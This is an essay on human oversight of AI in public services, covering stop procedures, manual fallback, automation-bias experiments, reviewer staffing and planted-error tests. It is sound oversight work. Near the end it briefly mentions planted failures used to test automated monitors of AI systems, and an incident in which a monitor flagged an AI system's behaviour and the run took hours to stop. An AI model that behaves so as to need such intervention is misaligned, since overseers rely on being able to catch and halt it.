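Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, a "stop" button or similar procedure must halt the system in a safe state. The EU's 2006 Machinery Directive requires emergency stops on most machines, except where one would not reduce the risk. Vought asks US agencies for a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm, but only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". A charter can be more specific than any of these by requiring each deployer to describe its system's safe state, say how long that state stays safe, and name who takes over before that time runs out.

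### Keeping people able to run the task by hand

A manual fallback needs enough people who can do the job and can get there in time. If the only operator who can set doses by hand lives 40 minutes away, the waterworks has no fallback for a fault that causes harm within 20 minutes. The agency has more time but too few caseworkers to screen every claim, so managers should decide beforehand which claims to check, perhaps a random sample plus any that staff have reported.

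The equipment must also work without the system that failed. At the waterworks, that means hand-operated valves, chlorine test kits and printed dosing tables. Caseworkers must be able to open claim files while the model is off.

Skill is harder to keep ready than equipment. Some of the most direct recent evidence on how AI affects skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI tool can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced such a tool with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found an adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and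 22.4% of 648 after.

A fall of six percentage points is large, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show that AI caused it. The two groups of patients differed, and adjusting for the known differences may not have been enough. Zhou also points out that the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can affect how much they find. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

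A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill among 13 doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI tool. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using the tool and 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that chance could easily explain. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the gain almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctors had done the examinations.

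Both results could be right. The Polish study counted adenomas of any size, so it could have detected a decline in finding small ones that the Norwegian measure would miss. The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a modest loss. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats the Polish finding as an early signal and concludes that such studies do not show how large or lasting the effect is.

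Both studies are weak evidence about a waterworks, because the doctors kept performing colonoscopies themselves throughout. An operator who never sets a dose gets far less practice, so Bainbridge's advice about regular hands-on work matters more there. A charter should also require deployers to measure how well people do the task unaided, once before introducing the AI and at intervals afterwards, because nobody can tell whether skill has faded without a baseline.

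Drills test the staff, equipment and skill together. In useful drills, which cover both day and night shifts, someone switches off the AI with little warning and times each stage of the response. The waterworks can use a simulator if a live drill would put the supply at risk. If operators take 25 minutes to get the dose under control, manual control does not protect the town from a 20-minute fault, and the waterworks needs a larger tank, a faster alarm or an automatic shut-off.

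### The state of the technical standards

A charter can refer to technical standards for the engineering detail, but some of the most relevant ones may still change. ISO/IEC TS 8200, the specification on controllability, came out in April 2024. It covers how to design and test the transfer of control, and any organisation that develops or uses AI can apply it. But it defines a controller as an "authorized human or another external agent", so a provider could satisfy it with a second computer that supervises the first. That may be good automatic protection, but it does not fulfil a promise of human control.

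ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), extends the specification to human control and monitoring. ISO and IEC proposed it as a draft international standard in November 2025, and the German comment period ended on 16 February 2026.

The draft European standard, prEN 18229-3, is more closely tied to the AI Act, and an annex matches its clauses to the Act's requirements. The draft has separate functional requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for moving the system to a safe state. DIN published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, so the final wording may differ.

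A charter that cites any of these documents should give the edition and date, so that a later revision does not change what signatories have promised. It should also state the required powers in its own words, because standards are often not free to read. A resident who wanted to check the waterworks' promise against TS 8200 would have to pay 159 Swiss francs for a copy.

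## How often human reviewers catch an AI system's errors

An overseer with a working override and plenty of time can still approve a wrong output because it looks right. Experiments mostly agree that people who work with an AI system usually make fewer mistakes than people who work alone, but often follow the system when it is wrong, even on cases they would have got right by themselves. How often they do this varies so much between tasks that no single catch rate describes human review.

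### How researchers measure automation bias

The simplest measure is the catch rate, the share of the AI's wrong outputs that reviewers correct. Automation bias is narrower. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI advice in pathology, describes a controlled way to measure it, in which researchers count the cases where a person abandons a correct judgement for a wrong AI output. By this measure, a caseworker who accepts a wrong flag shows no automation bias if they would have misjudged the claim anyway, even though the claimant still loses the payment.

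To count such cases, researchers need to know what the person would have decided alone. They can ask for the person's answer before showing the AI's, or have the same person judge the same case with and without the AI's help. Some experiments only compare people's accuracy when the AI is right with their accuracy when it is wrong. That can exaggerate the bias, because an AI system may fail mostly on cases that people also find hard.

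### Experiments with clinicians

Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where surgery or a panel of specialists can often show whether the clinician or the AI was right. In a 2026 experiment, *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right far less often when an AI tool suggested the wrong diagnosis than when it suggested the right one. Their confidence did not vary noticeably with whether the tool was right. They felt somewhat more confident with the tool switched on, though the increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

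The losses were smaller in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* (2025), a radiography experiment that compared participants' diagnoses before and after they saw the AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students).

Training does not stop reviewers from missing an AI system's errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Researchers had planted serious errors in the advice one group received, and that group did significantly worse than the group that received correct advice. Part of the gap is therefore help that the first group missed, rather than harm from the errors.

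The most dramatic figures come from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of those 12 mammograms correctly. The product was simulated, and few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong in 30% of cases, so the results are better evidence of how far people can follow a trusted machine than of how often they do so at work.

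In another older experiment, which used a real AI system, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals each read 200 knee MRI scans for a torn ligament, once with AI and once without, in random order and 14 days apart. With AI, their average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. They still made 290 mistakes, and the researchers attributed 132 of these (45.5%) to automation bias, meaning the clinician was right without the AI but went along with its wrong diagnosis when using it.

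The 45.5% figure is high partly because the AI had eliminated so many of the clinicians' other mistakes. It is not the share of the AI's errors that clinicians accepted. A correct AI diagnosis corrected a clinician's mistake 833 times, more than six times as often as a wrong one misled a clinician.

The researchers' breakdown of all 8,000 readings also allows a rough calculation of the catch rate. The AI was wrong in 9.1% of the readings. Clinicians who saw these wrong diagnoses gave the right answer about 67% of the time, compared with 77% on the same scans without AI. The table shows this result alongside those from the other experiments that allow a similar comparison.

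| Task | Reviewers | Right answers when the AI was wrong | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autism diagnosis (2026) | Clinicians | 40.0% | 62.5% when the AI was right |
| Mammograms (2023) | Inexperienced radiologists | 19.8% | 79.7% when the AI was right |
| Mammograms (2023) | Very experienced radiologists | 45.5% | 82.3% when the AI was right |
| Knee scans (older) | Clinicians with varied expertise | 67% | 77% on the same scans without AI |

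Before the knee test, the researchers showed the clinicians examples of the AI's mistakes and warned them not to rely on it completely. The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians afterwards, and all 20 denied that the AI had misled them. A deployer will therefore learn little by asking its overseers whether they have automation bias.

Automation bias predates modern AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites a 2017 analysis of earlier clinical software, in which faulty advice made a wrong judgement 26% more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the bias persists with new AI tools and that its size depends on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. None of these experiments involved benefit claims or chlorine doses, so the agency and the waterworks cannot use them to estimate how often their own reviewers will catch errors.

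### Whether reviewers prevent discrimination

A discriminatory output is harder to spot than a wrong diagnosis, because each decision can look reasonable by itself. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes an experiment in which people chose three of five job candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, and details such as their names signalled their race. Researchers simulated AI recommendations to control how biased they were, and participants' choices mirrored that bias.

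The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found a more complicated pattern when it tested experienced professionals (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). It first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do sums and play a game that tested whether they repaid money. It then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these applicants, and paid the professionals according to how a chosen applicant had performed.

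About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest used a "generic" AI that took both into account and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. With the discriminatory AI, they disadvantaged women and Italians. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's policy design team, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

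Yet the professionals often rejected the AI's recommendations. Even when it graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. So people can often reject an AI system's advice and still fail to stop its discrimination, because they reject it for the wrong reasons or in the wrong cases.

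This was an online task with small payments, and a real bank has policies, as well as colleagues and lawyers who might notice a pattern. But follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals gave little reason to expect individual reviewers to resist. They put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

### Whether a person and an AI do better together

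A reviewer who catches some of an AI system's errors may still not improve accuracy if they also change correct outputs to wrong ones. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated analysis that pools the results of many experiments, found that people working with AI did better than people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations across 1,955 comparisons, which is by convention a medium-sized gain. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

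An earlier analysis in the same line of research, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), found a gain of 0.64 and a loss of 0.23 in experiments published between 2020 and 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at the studies from 2022 and 2023. The 2026 figures do not support reading this as a sign that people were learning to work with newer systems. The loss is at least as large as before, though the older estimate lies within the newer one's margin of error.

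Vaccaro and colleagues also found that combining a person with an AI tended to beat both when people outperformed the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. If the agency's model became more accurate than its caseworkers, a rule that they re-decide every flag could therefore increase errors.

That is only a tendency, and results varied greatly between experiments, with chance explaining very little of the variation. The knee clinicians were an exception. The AI was right in about 91% of readings, more often than the average clinician, yet clinicians with AI reached 96.4%. An overseer who steps in only when something looks wrong may also do better than one who decides every case with the AI's advice on the screen, and accuracy is only one reason for review.

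### Evidence from real decisions

Good field data on catch rates are scarce because, outside experiments, often nobody knows which outputs are wrong. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, cites an older study of software that reads electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The study examined cases in which the software had wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of the cases, and 10% of the cases led to unnecessary drug treatment. That software was far simpler than current AI, but the clinicians did not know that researchers would later check their work.

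For public bodies, the evidence is often an impression that staff follow the tool. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using a system called HART, which rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision to charge someone or offer a rehabilitation programme. The EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, reports that officers frequently followed the system and calls this a classic case of automation bias. It may have been, but the EDPS does not report how often officers followed the ratings or how many ratings were wrong. Without those figures, officers could have followed the system frequently because it was usually right.

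Officials may have reasons to go along with a tool they doubt. The EDPS notes that operators fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later proves correct. At the benefits agency, a caseworker who cancels a flag on a claim that turns out to be fraudulent has made a visible mistake that can be traced to them. Confirming a wrong flag is safer for the caseworker, because it follows procedure and the claimant may never appeal.

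An AI system's reliability can also make its errors harder to catch. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that clinicians who rarely see a system make errors may miss the few that occur. Bainbridge gave a similar warning about control-room operators.

### Why a low override rate proves nothing by itself

The rate at which staff override a tool does not show how many of its errors they catch, though critics often cite a low rate against the tool and defenders may cite the same rate as proof that it works. Suppose the agency's model flags 1,000 claims and caseworkers cancel 20 of the flags, an override rate of 2%. The caseworkers caught every wrong flag if those 20 were the only ones, but they missed at least 380 if 400 were wrong.

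A high override rate doesn't show that review is working either. If 100 of the 1,000 flags were wrong and caseworkers cancelled 300 at random, they would catch about 30 of the errors and drop about 270 flags that deserved an investigation. Similarly, the professionals in Gaudeul's experiment rejected much of the AI's advice without getting better results.

To interpret an override rate, the agency needs an independent estimate of how many outputs were wrong. It could get one by having someone reinvestigate a sample of flagged cases without seeing the score or the first caseworker's decision. Even without that estimate, a change in the rate can be a useful warning. If overrides fall from 8% to 1% in six months and nobody has improved the model, someone should find out whether the caseworkers have stopped reading the files.

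The time people spend on each case is a similarly limited measure of how well they check it. With AI, the clinicians reading knee scans took 9.4 seconds per scan instead of 14.0 and were more accurate. But some reviews are too short to be real checks. If a claim file takes ten minutes to read, a caseworker who approves a flag after five seconds has not read it. So a deployer should first measure how long a proper check takes, then compare reviewers' times with that.

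### Green's argument against oversight requirements

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green used similar evidence to argue that people are mostly unable to do what oversight policies require of them, and that the policies themselves cause harm. An agency can answer doubts about a flawed tool by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, so the requirement helps to legitimise a tool the agency should not have bought. When the tool fails, the blame falls on front-line staff who did not choose it and could not correct it.

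Part of his case rested on experiments that he and Yiling Chen published in 2019, before the current generation of AI. Participants predicted defendants' behaviour with the help of a risk score. They did worse than the score alone, and the score influenced their predictions differently depending on the defendant's race. Gaube and colleagues cite this work as evidence that overseers can introduce errors and biases of their own.

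Green's point about blame has become widely accepted. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to do so. The EDPS also says that including a human should not be a way to deflect accountability for the system's decisions. Its example is the algorithm that Ofqual, England's exam regulator, used to standardise grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

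Experiments support the claim that reviewers miss many errors, though the knee study shows that "unable" is too strong as a general description. The claim about legitimacy is plausible and fits the Ofqual case, but it is much harder to test. Confirming it would require evidence that agencies adopt worse tools when the rules call for a human reviewer than when they don't.

Removing the reviewer would not fix a bad tool either. In Michigan, the fraud findings that no human reviewed were wrong even more often than the reviewed ones. Corrêa and colleagues list some of the same weaknesses as Green, including over-reliance and lack of time and knowledge, but still prefer to have the extra safeguard, at least from a regulator's point of view.

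Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm in the first place, show evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review before adopting the algorithm. A charter can follow this order. The benefits agency would have to show that its fraud model is accurate enough to use before it could count the caseworkers' review as a further protection. The agency would also remain responsible for errors that a caseworker had no realistic chance of catching.

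### When reviewers do help

Defenders of human review usually reply that it works when reviewers have information the system lacks, when people can detect the errors, and when the work is designed around checking. The evidence for these conditions varies a good deal.

**Reviewers can sometimes find information that the system lacks.** For example, a caseworker can phone a claimant and learn that two claims share a bank account because the claimants are married. The case for this sort of review is strong in principle. It is consistent with the finding that combinations of people and AI do best when the people outperform the AI, but that finding does not show that extra information made the difference. Gaudeul's experiment could not test this because the professionals saw only the facts that the models could use. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, found in a case study of lending that human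 judgement matters most in ambiguous cases. But the study has no error rates, so it cannot show that lenders judge those cases correctly.

**Errors that people can detect.** More direct evidence comes from *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), in which people checked whether court files met the requirements for a ruling against someone who had not responded to a debt claim. An AI assistant that gave them citations to check raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut their review time by 24% to 34%. Errors on one requirement, the balance of the debt, fell by 62%. The experiment measured how well people reviewed the files, not whether they caught errors planted in the AI's output, but it suggests that reviewers do well when they can compare a claim with the page it came from.

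Explaining how the AI reached its answer seems to help less. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports an older experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which deliberately biased AI predictions reduced clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. With explanations added, accuracy was 63.9%, a difference that chance could explain. A link to the two bank records behind a flag would probably help the agency's reviewers more than a chart of how heavily the model weighed each factor.

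The best evidence is for designing work around checking, and it includes a randomised trial from 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, which contained serious planted errors in three of the cases. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT generally is and a traffic-light rating of its advice on each case. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other group, but the margin of error ran from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be small. The ratings came from three other AI models, and they would help less if those models tended to make the same mistakes as ChatGPT.

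Designers can also withhold advice that is likely to mislead. The knee researchers found a range of AI outputs for which clinicians did worse with the AI than without it, and calculated that hiding these would have cut automation bias by 41.7%. They simulated this instead of testing it on clinicians. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) studied a second model that decides which predictions to hold back, and found that it can improve the joint performance of humans and AI (*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence collaborative performance*).

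Small details of the screen may also affect how often reviewers catch errors. RSNA's *AI Boosts Accuracy and Interobserver Agreement of Knee Osteoarthritis Grading* describes a tool that filled in the grade in advance, so accepting it was the reader's easiest option. Automation bias appeared in about a third of the inaccurate grades. The agency could leave the decision field blank and ask for a reason whichever way the caseworker decides, so that confirming a flag takes as much effort as cancelling it.

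Requiring reviewers to check every AI output may be the wrong design. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades on 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's known weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases. The workshops did not measure whether these approaches caught more errors, and a reviewer who looks only for known weaknesses will miss new ones.

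A more demanding option is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) notes that statistically combining independent human and AI judgments reliably produces better results than either alone, but the benefit is much less certain when people work from the AI's output. The agency could give caseworkers some of the files without the score, have them record a decision, and send every disagreement with the model to a second caseworker. This would take more staff time than confirming flags, but the first caseworker could not copy the model.

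## Staffing the oversight role and testing that it works

An overseer with a working override will still miss errors if they have one minute per case or expect trouble for disagreeing with the model. Managers at the benefits agency and the waterworks control how much time overseers get and how they are treated when they disagree, so they can fix these problems before relying on the review and then test whether it catches errors.

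### The four conditions for an effective overseer

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for effective oversight: causal power (an action that would avert the harm is available to the overseer), epistemic access (they know about the risk and the action), self-control (they can choose the action and carry it through) and fitting intentions (they want to take it).

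Meeting one condition well does not make up for failing another. A skilled and willing operator can't prevent harm with a stop button that doesn't work, which Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option". A right to object is equally useless if managers ignore objections by default. An operator's self-control also depends heavily on the job. If monitoring is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, replacing the operator won't help.

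On this account, only a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for preventing the harm, so caseworkers without authority, information or time do not deserve blame for a wrong flag. People in that position seem to sense this. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment about a drone crash in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one.

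To use the conditions, a deployer has to turn each one into something an outsider can check. Intentions are the hardest to check because nobody can see whether a caseworker wants to catch errors. An outsider can instead check what the job rewards and punishes.

| Condition | What to check | Benefits agency | Waterworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Authority | Caseworkers can cancel a flag and release the payment themselves | Any shift operator can take the controller offline without asking |
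| Epistemic access | Information | Caseworkers can open the full claim file and the records behind the flag | Operators have a chlorine reading that does not come through the controller |
| Self-control | Workload | A limit on flags per shift leaves enough time for each | Operators get breaks and have no second task while monitoring |
| Fitting intentions | Freedom from penalties for overriding | Pay and appraisals do not depend on confirming flags | Nobody suffers for an unnecessary shutdown made in good faith |

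The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, covers much of this table. Two of its items concern authority. The job description should state that operators may override the system, and operators should be able to halt it without reprisal if they suspect a systemic fault. An agency could satisfy both items by pointing to a policy document, so it is better to ask when an operator last overrode or halted the system and what happened to them afterwards.

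Overseers may lack information because the deployer never had it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines recruitment systems that one company builds on another's general-purpose model. The company may be unable to get technical details from the model's developer, which makes it hard for the deployer to oversee the finished system. The agency should ask for these details before it signs a contract, while it can still choose another product. The EDPS warns that a change in the system's logic can make earlier training obsolete, so the agency also needs to review its overseers' training after each update.

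Penalties for overriding can be informal. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people may let a wrong output stand if overriding it means filing a report. A caseworker whose bonus depends on fraud savings also has a financial reason to confirm every flag. Conversely, people in badly designed jobs sometimes override outputs just to feel needed. The agency should reward neither confirming nor overriding, and should compare how it treated staff who wrongly cancelled a flag with how it treated those who wrongly confirmed one.

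At the start of a shift, an overseer can use a shorter checklist:

- How does the overseer stop the system, and does the control work today?
- Which kinds of error has this version of the system made?
- What evidence can the overseer check that does not come from the system?
- How many cases are waiting, and how many minutes does that leave for each?
- Who takes over if the overseer is too tired to judge well?
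- Who settles a disagreement between two reviewers?

If nobody can answer one of these, the shift leader should slow the system down until somebody can.

### How many reviewers the agency needs

Suppose the agency's model flags 10,000 claims a month. A proper check takes 12 minutes, ten to read the file and two to decide and record the reasons. After leave, training and meetings, each reviewer has 120 hours a month for this work.

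**10,000 × 12 minutes = 2,000 hours**

**2,000 hours ÷ 120 hours ≈ 17 reviewers**

If each check takes one minute, the same flags need only 167 hours, or fewer than two reviewers.

A team of seventeen reviewers has time to read the files, but a team of two only has time to glance at a score and click, so its approval adds hardly any independent judgement. One minute can be enough for a narrow task, such as checking that the account number in the flag matches the one on the claim. The agency should then describe the work as an account check and not tell claimants that a person reviewed the decision.

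Outsiders can also work backwards from the agency's budget. If it pays for five reviewers, they have 600 hours a month, or 3.6 minutes per flag. Managers then have to explain how anyone can check a claim in that time, flag fewer claims, or hire more people.

Seventeen reviewers is a minimum, because it leaves almost no slack. In a month with 12,000 flags, about 1,800 would be left unreviewed, and those claimants might be waiting for their money. The EDPS also recommends that more than one person independently check high-impact decisions, such as withdrawing funds. Two full checks of every flag would take 34 reviewers, but the agency could save the second check for cases where the first reviewer wants to stop the payment.

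Reviewing only some outputs saves time, but how much depends on the system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work, while the other needed 29.6%. If those shares applied to the agency's 10,000 claims, the difference would be about 190 hours of review a month, which is more than one and a half reviewers' work. Accuracy alone is a poor guide to staffing costs. Besides the outputs selected for review, the agency would have to check a random sample of the rest, since a wrong output can look routine.

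### When review reduces errors

Because reviewers sometimes overturn correct outputs, the net effect of review depends on three quantities:

- *p*, the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong
- *d*, the share of those errors that reviewers catch
- *f*, the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly overturn

**Error rate after review = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f**

The first part of the sum is the errors that reviewers miss, and the second is the errors they introduce. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of errors (*d* = 0.6) and wrongly overturn 2% of correct outputs (*f* = 0.02). The table shows what happens to 10,000 flags.

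| | Model wrong 5% of the time | Model wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags before review | 500 | 100 |
| Wrong flags that reviewers miss | 200 | 40 |
| Correct flags that reviewers cancel | 190 | 198 |
| Total errors after review | 390 (3.9%) | 238 (about 2.4%) |

The same reviewers reduce errors with the first model but increase them with the second. They catch as many errors as they introduce when *p* = *f* ÷ (*d* + *f*), which here is 0.02 ÷ 0.62, or about 3.2%.

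Hurried checks raise the break-even point. If one-minute checks lowered *d* to 0.2 and left *f* unchanged, review would help only if the model were wrong more than about 9% of the time. If the model were wrong 5% of the time, the agency's two reviewers would raise the error rate to 5.9%.

The formula assumes that someone reviews every output, that each output is either right or wrong, and that reviewers correct every error they catch. The last assumption is more realistic for a flag than for a chlorine dose, because an operator who notices a wrong dose may replace it with another wrong dose. The formula also treats *d* and *f* as fixed, although people may miss more errors when errors are rare.

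It also counts all errors equally. A wrong flag can leave a claimant without rent money, while a wrongly cancelled flag may let some fraud go undetected. If the agency considers a wrong flag *w* times as bad as a wrongly cancelled one, the break-even point becomes *f* ÷ (*wd* + *f*). With *w* = 5 it falls to about 0.7%, and reviewing the more accurate model is worthwhile after all. The choice of *w* is a value judgement, so managers should make it openly.

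Review matters for accuracy, but also because claimants need someone who can hear them, give reasons and reconsider. If the model's error rate is below the break-even point, the agency can keep hearings and appeals for everyone and send reviewers only the kinds of flag that are wrong more often.

A very bad model, by contrast, makes review look valuable. If the model were wrong 30% of the time, the same reviewers would reduce errors to 13.4%, still more than one decision in eight. The EDPS sensibly argues that a system that needs frequent intervention to avoid harm should not be used until someone has fixed it.

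### Planted errors

The agency cannot work out *d* from override records, so it has to measure it. It can do this by planting errors. Someone prepares cases with a known right answer, makes the AI's output wrong in some of them, and mixes them all into the reviewers' work.

Other sectors already test human reviewers by planting known cases in their work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from the United States. The Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray images, and clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples. AI companies are behind. Apollo Research, the safety organisation where Pistillo and colleagues work, has planted failures to test automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but Pistillo and colleagues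 found no public test of the people who review what such monitors flag.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) sets out a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, which the agency could adapt as follows:

1. An experienced investigator works out the right answer without seeing the model's output.
2. The investigator stores the answer and the evidence for it.
3. Someone introduces one known error, such as a fraud flag on a married couple who share a bank account.
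4. Some reviewers handle the case as ordinary work, and others handle it after a warning to look for errors.
5. The agency records what the reviewers could see, what they decided and how long they took.

If the warned reviewers do much better than the others, the staff can recognise the error but don't usually look for it. Changing their work would then be more useful than giving them more training in how to recognise the error.

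If reviewers catch 120 of 200 planted errors, the catch rate is 60%. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(*d*(1 − *d*) ÷ *n*), where *d* is the catch rate and *n* is the number of planted errors. Here the margin is about 7 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 53% and 67%. With only 20 planted errors, the margin would be about 21 points.

The test must also include correct outputs. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) points out that people who reject everything would otherwise seem to detect errors perfectly. Measuring *f* takes many cases because it is small. If reviewers overturn 4 of 200 correct outputs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. The break-even point could then range from about 1% to 8%, which is too wide to show whether review helps. With 1,000 correct outputs, the margin of error on *f* would be about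 one percentage point.

Gan and Gan compare reviewers using a sensitivity index, *z*(*d*) − *z*(*f*), where *d* is the share of errors caught, *f* is the share of correct outputs wrongly overturned, and *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors and wrongly overturns 2% of correct outputs scores 2.3. One who catches 80% but wrongly overturns 10% scores 2.1. The second reviewer overturns more outputs but is slightly worse at distinguishing errors from correct outputs.

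Deciding where to run the test is harder. AESIA would allow planted errors only in test environments, because in live use they could lead to a real mistake. In its example, a system proposes an amount of aid that doesn't fit a family's income and needs, and the official has to notice and give the right range. The EDPS recommends planting anomalies regularly wherever this does not affect individuals. A test environment is safer, but reviewers may know they are taking a test. Pistillo and colleagues warn that people behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, so the results probably overstate how many errors reviewers catch in everyday work.

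The agency could put files about invented claimants into the normal queue, with a software block that stops any decision on them from taking effect. Checking 200 such files takes about 40 hours, so the agency should spread them over several months to avoid delaying real claimants. The waterworks should plant its errors in a simulator.

The agency's reviewers fail the test if they catch fewer errors than the agency assumed when it justified using the model. They can also fail on one kind of error even if their average catch rate is high enough, for instance by catching most wrong bank matches but few wrong flags on people with foreign names. The test only measures the kinds of error planted in it, so the agency should take its examples from successful appeals and other known mistakes.

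### Blind second review and time logs

A second reviewer who rechecks a random sample of real cases, without seeing the model's output or the first decision, can find errors that nobody thought to plant. A third person settles any disagreement. The EDPS gives sampling 10% of decision logs as an example. Rechecking 10% of flags would take the agency 200 hours a month, or nearly two more reviewers. The agency should also sample claims that the model never flagged.

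This method shows how often the model is wrong, but measures the catch rate less precisely. If 5% of flags are wrong, a sample of 1,000 contains about 50 wrong ones, and the margin of error on a 60% catch rate is about 14 percentage points. That is twice the margin with 200 planted errors, so it makes sense to use both tests.

The first reviewers fail the test if the second review shows that many of the flags they confirmed were wrong. If the two groups disagree about as often as they would by guessing, the agency has a more basic problem, because its staff have no shared idea of what counts as suspicious.

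If the staffing plan allows 12 minutes for each check but time logs show that a typical check takes 50 seconds, the oversight is failing, because the agency is paying for seventeen reviewers and getting the review that two could provide. A sharp drop in checking time towards the end of each shift suggests fatigue. But reviewers who know that managers judge them by the log can leave a file open without reading it. The agency should therefore also record which documents reviewers open, and use the logs to adjust workloads before it considers disciplining anyone.

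The logs should cover the whole delay from the AI's action to the repair. Pistillo and colleagues divide this into the time until a monitor flags the problem, until a person starts reviewing it, and until someone fixes it. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an AI system's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but it then took 2.5 hours to stop the run. A log that recorded only how quickly the reviewer responded would have missed the longest part of the delay.

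### Stop and takeover drills

A stop drill tests both the overseer's authority and the equipment. On an ordinary shift, a supervisor tells the waterworks operator to treat the controller as faulty, and watches. The waterworks fails the drill if the operator phones a manager for permission, can't find the switch, or uses the switch but the controller keeps changing the dose. The agency fails if its model stops but the payments the model was holding stay on hold.

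In a takeover drill, staff must do the task without the AI. The waterworks fails if staff cannot bring the dose back into the safe range within the time limit, or if only one person on the rota can do so. The agency fails if its caseworkers cannot choose which claims to check without the model's scores. Gan and Gan caution against relying on an impressive demonstration with every resource available, so the drill should use only the staff and equipment that would be available in a real failure.

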